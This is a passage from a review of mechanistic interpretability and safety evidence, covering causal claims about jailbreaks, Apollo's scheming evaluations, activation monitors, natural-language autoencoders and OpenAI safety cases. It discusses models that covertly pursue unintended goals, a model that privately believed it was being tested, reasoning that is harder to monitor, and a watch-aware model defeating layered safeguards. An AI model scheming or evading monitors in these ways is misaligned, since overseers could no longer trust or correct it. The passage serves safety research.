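For future models, an explanation of how training shapes behavior may be more useful. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the organization made these evaluations its second priority because they cannot show what the next generation of models will do. Its main research now concerns how trends in training, such as more reinforcement learning on long tasks, shape behavior. Such a theory could support a prediction about a model that does not exist yet, and it need not include a circuit.

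Mechanistic evidence would be most valuable for claims that a model lacks some behavior or knowledge, if researchers could get enough of it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, observes that people can discover a jailbreak only by trying it. He argues that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and list the dangerous knowledge the model has. Looking inside would be far better than relying on the $3/n$ bound, because it would cover prompts that nobody has tried.

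It would also require an account of every route to a harmful answer, including routes that are inactive on all the prompts researchers have studied. Gong and colleagues' proof about dormant backups shows that tests of one component at a time can miss such routes entirely. Nobody has an account this complete for a large language model, so for now the argument gives a reason to do the research but no evidence that a particular model is safe.

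### Matching claims to the causal ladder

Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's hierarchy to check whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. The table applies the hierarchy's three levels to a jailbreak. Here $h$ is the model's activations at some layer, $y$ is whether the model refuses, and $x_0$ is a particular prompt. The operator $do$ means that a researcher sets the activations to a value $\tilde h$ rather than just observing them.

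| Level | Question | In symbols | Safety claim it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Do these activations predict refusal? | $p(y \mid h) \neq p(y)$ | A detector works on this kind of input |
| Intervention | Does changing them alter how often the model refuses? | $p(y \mid do(h := \tilde h)) \neq p(y)$ | These activations affect refusal |
| Counterfactual | Would this change have made the model refuse this jailbreak? | $y_{h \leftarrow \tilde h}(x_0) = \text{refusal}$ | This is why the safeguard failed here |

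Joshi and colleagues used the hierarchy to compare 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with their evidence, and found that readers could take about half to mean more than the methods had established. They judged the strength of each claim mainly by its verb, such as "encodes" or "mediates", and they acknowledge that these verbs may be conventions of the field. The result is therefore better evidence of loose wording than of wrong findings. That wording still matters if someone deciding whether to approve a model takes "this circuit mediates refusal" to mean that the circuit controls refusal everywhere.

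Some of the framework's requirements are easy to meet. A researcher can state in a paragraph exactly which quantity she measured, on which inputs and with which intervention. She can also test whether components are both necessary and sufficient, at least on average over many prompts.

The counterfactual level is harder, though perhaps not for every question. Joshi and colleagues consider counterfactual guarantees exceptionally difficult to obtain in practice. They classify necessity on a single prompt as counterfactual, because it means that ablating a set of components $S$ would have changed that particular answer:

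$$y_{h_S \leftarrow 0}(x_0) \neq y(x_0)$$

In medicine, nobody can observe this kind of difference directly, because a doctor cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. With a neural network, a researcher can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and keep everything else the same, including the random numbers used to select each word. The difference between the two outputs is the effect of that ablation for that prompt.

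The same difficulty arises again when the question is about a concept. After a jailbreak, an investigator may want to know whether the model would have refused if it had recognized the request as harmful. To test this, she needs a change to the activations that adds this recognition and nothing else. She also has to decide whether to let later components respond to the change or hold them at their original values, and the two choices can give different answers. Joshi and colleagues list the question of when activation patching amounts to a true counterfactual as an open research problem. The problem is harder for AI agents, because a different first action leads to different replies from websites and people, which the investigator would also have to simulate.

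Joshi and colleagues also want researchers who call a circuit *the* mechanism to rule out alternatives. Few studies of large models could do this, because many circuits can pass the same test. Most safety claims don't need it, since a component can cause a behavior even if other components could also produce it. But researchers who claim to have removed a behavior need to know that nothing left in the model can still produce it, which can be as hard as ruling out alternative circuits.

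Claims about absence and about new conditions do not fit on any one level, because both concern inputs that nobody has tried. For these claims, the framework relies on transportability, the theory of when a causal effect found in one population carries over to another. The theory requires researchers to say how the two populations differ. They can do that for paraphrases of a known prompt and then test whether the effect survives, but not for a model that nobody has trained.

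### How much mechanism developers ask for

Nanda and colleagues have largely given up on complete reverse engineering as a near-term goal. They consider it far out of reach, though still one reasonable bet among several. One reason is self-repair, which prevents causal interventions from giving clean information. They propose judging interpretability by proxy tasks, measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal. They suggest starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning.

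The best evidence for this approach is their experience with sparse autoencoders, which break activations into features that people can try to name. They had expected a classifier built on a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly did not. It took a test on a task to show that an explanation people can read does not necessarily generalize.

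Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task means little unless it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail on the real goal. This objection is fair when a proxy is chosen carelessly, but Nanda and colleagues make much the same point about their own method and advise researchers to keep looking for ways their proxies could fail. They also accept tasks that test understanding, such as predicting the result of an intervention or finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing. Joshi and colleagues want the conditions for generalization stated before anyone relies on a method in a safety-critical setting, while Nanda and colleagues would use what works and look for failures as they go.

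Anthropic's interpretability team has similarly changed its focus, Lindsey wrote in December 2026. The team historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, but now concentrates more on work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

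This is an argument for looking inside models, but not necessarily for verifying circuits. The team wants monitors that read activations, and a well-validated signature can be enough to support a claim about detection. The team also investigates why models misbehaved in real incidents, such as cyberattacks on real systems. Those explanations are causal claims, so they need interventions on the model's internals or its prompt.

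Such an investigation can proceed without a circuit, as a tool from the same company shows. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed that the model sometimes believed it was being tested when its output did not mention this. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions, so a plausible description could be wrong. The researchers checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompt. In a test on a deliberately misaligned model, AI agents with the tool investigated more successfully than agents without it.

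OpenAI has put more emphasis on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is acceptable, and which other safety-critical industries already use. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company treats full safety cases as an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigor of aviation or nuclear power. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to release.

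A safety case helps clarify what evidence each claim needs. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) sketches a safety case covering two hazards, deceptive alignment and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In deceptive alignment, a model behaves well because it is being trained or tested, so clean test results are weak evidence of safety and evidence from inside the model matters more. When a hazard depends on what the model can do, researchers can measure much of the risk by trying to elicit the capability.

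OpenAI's November account also describes several layers of protection, including isolated environments for models in research, alignment tests, close monitoring and safeguards that block harmful use. Whether an isolated environment works does not depend on the model's circuits. Having several layers also makes safety depend less on any one claim. If a detector and a separate safeguard each miss 10% of harmful actions, and they fail independently, only 1% get past both. But a model that recognizes when it is being watched could defeat both at once. Showing that two safeguards do not share a weakness may be one of the better uses of causal evidence.

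Barez and colleagues also treat mechanistic interpretability as one method among many. In their November 2026 survey, they warn that standard behavioral measures, such as training on human feedback and deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior, are not robust to deceptive alignment. The risks they list for mechanistic work include false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding, failures in deployment, misuse by attackers and neglect of other research. One of their open problems is when safety requires a mechanistic understanding at all.
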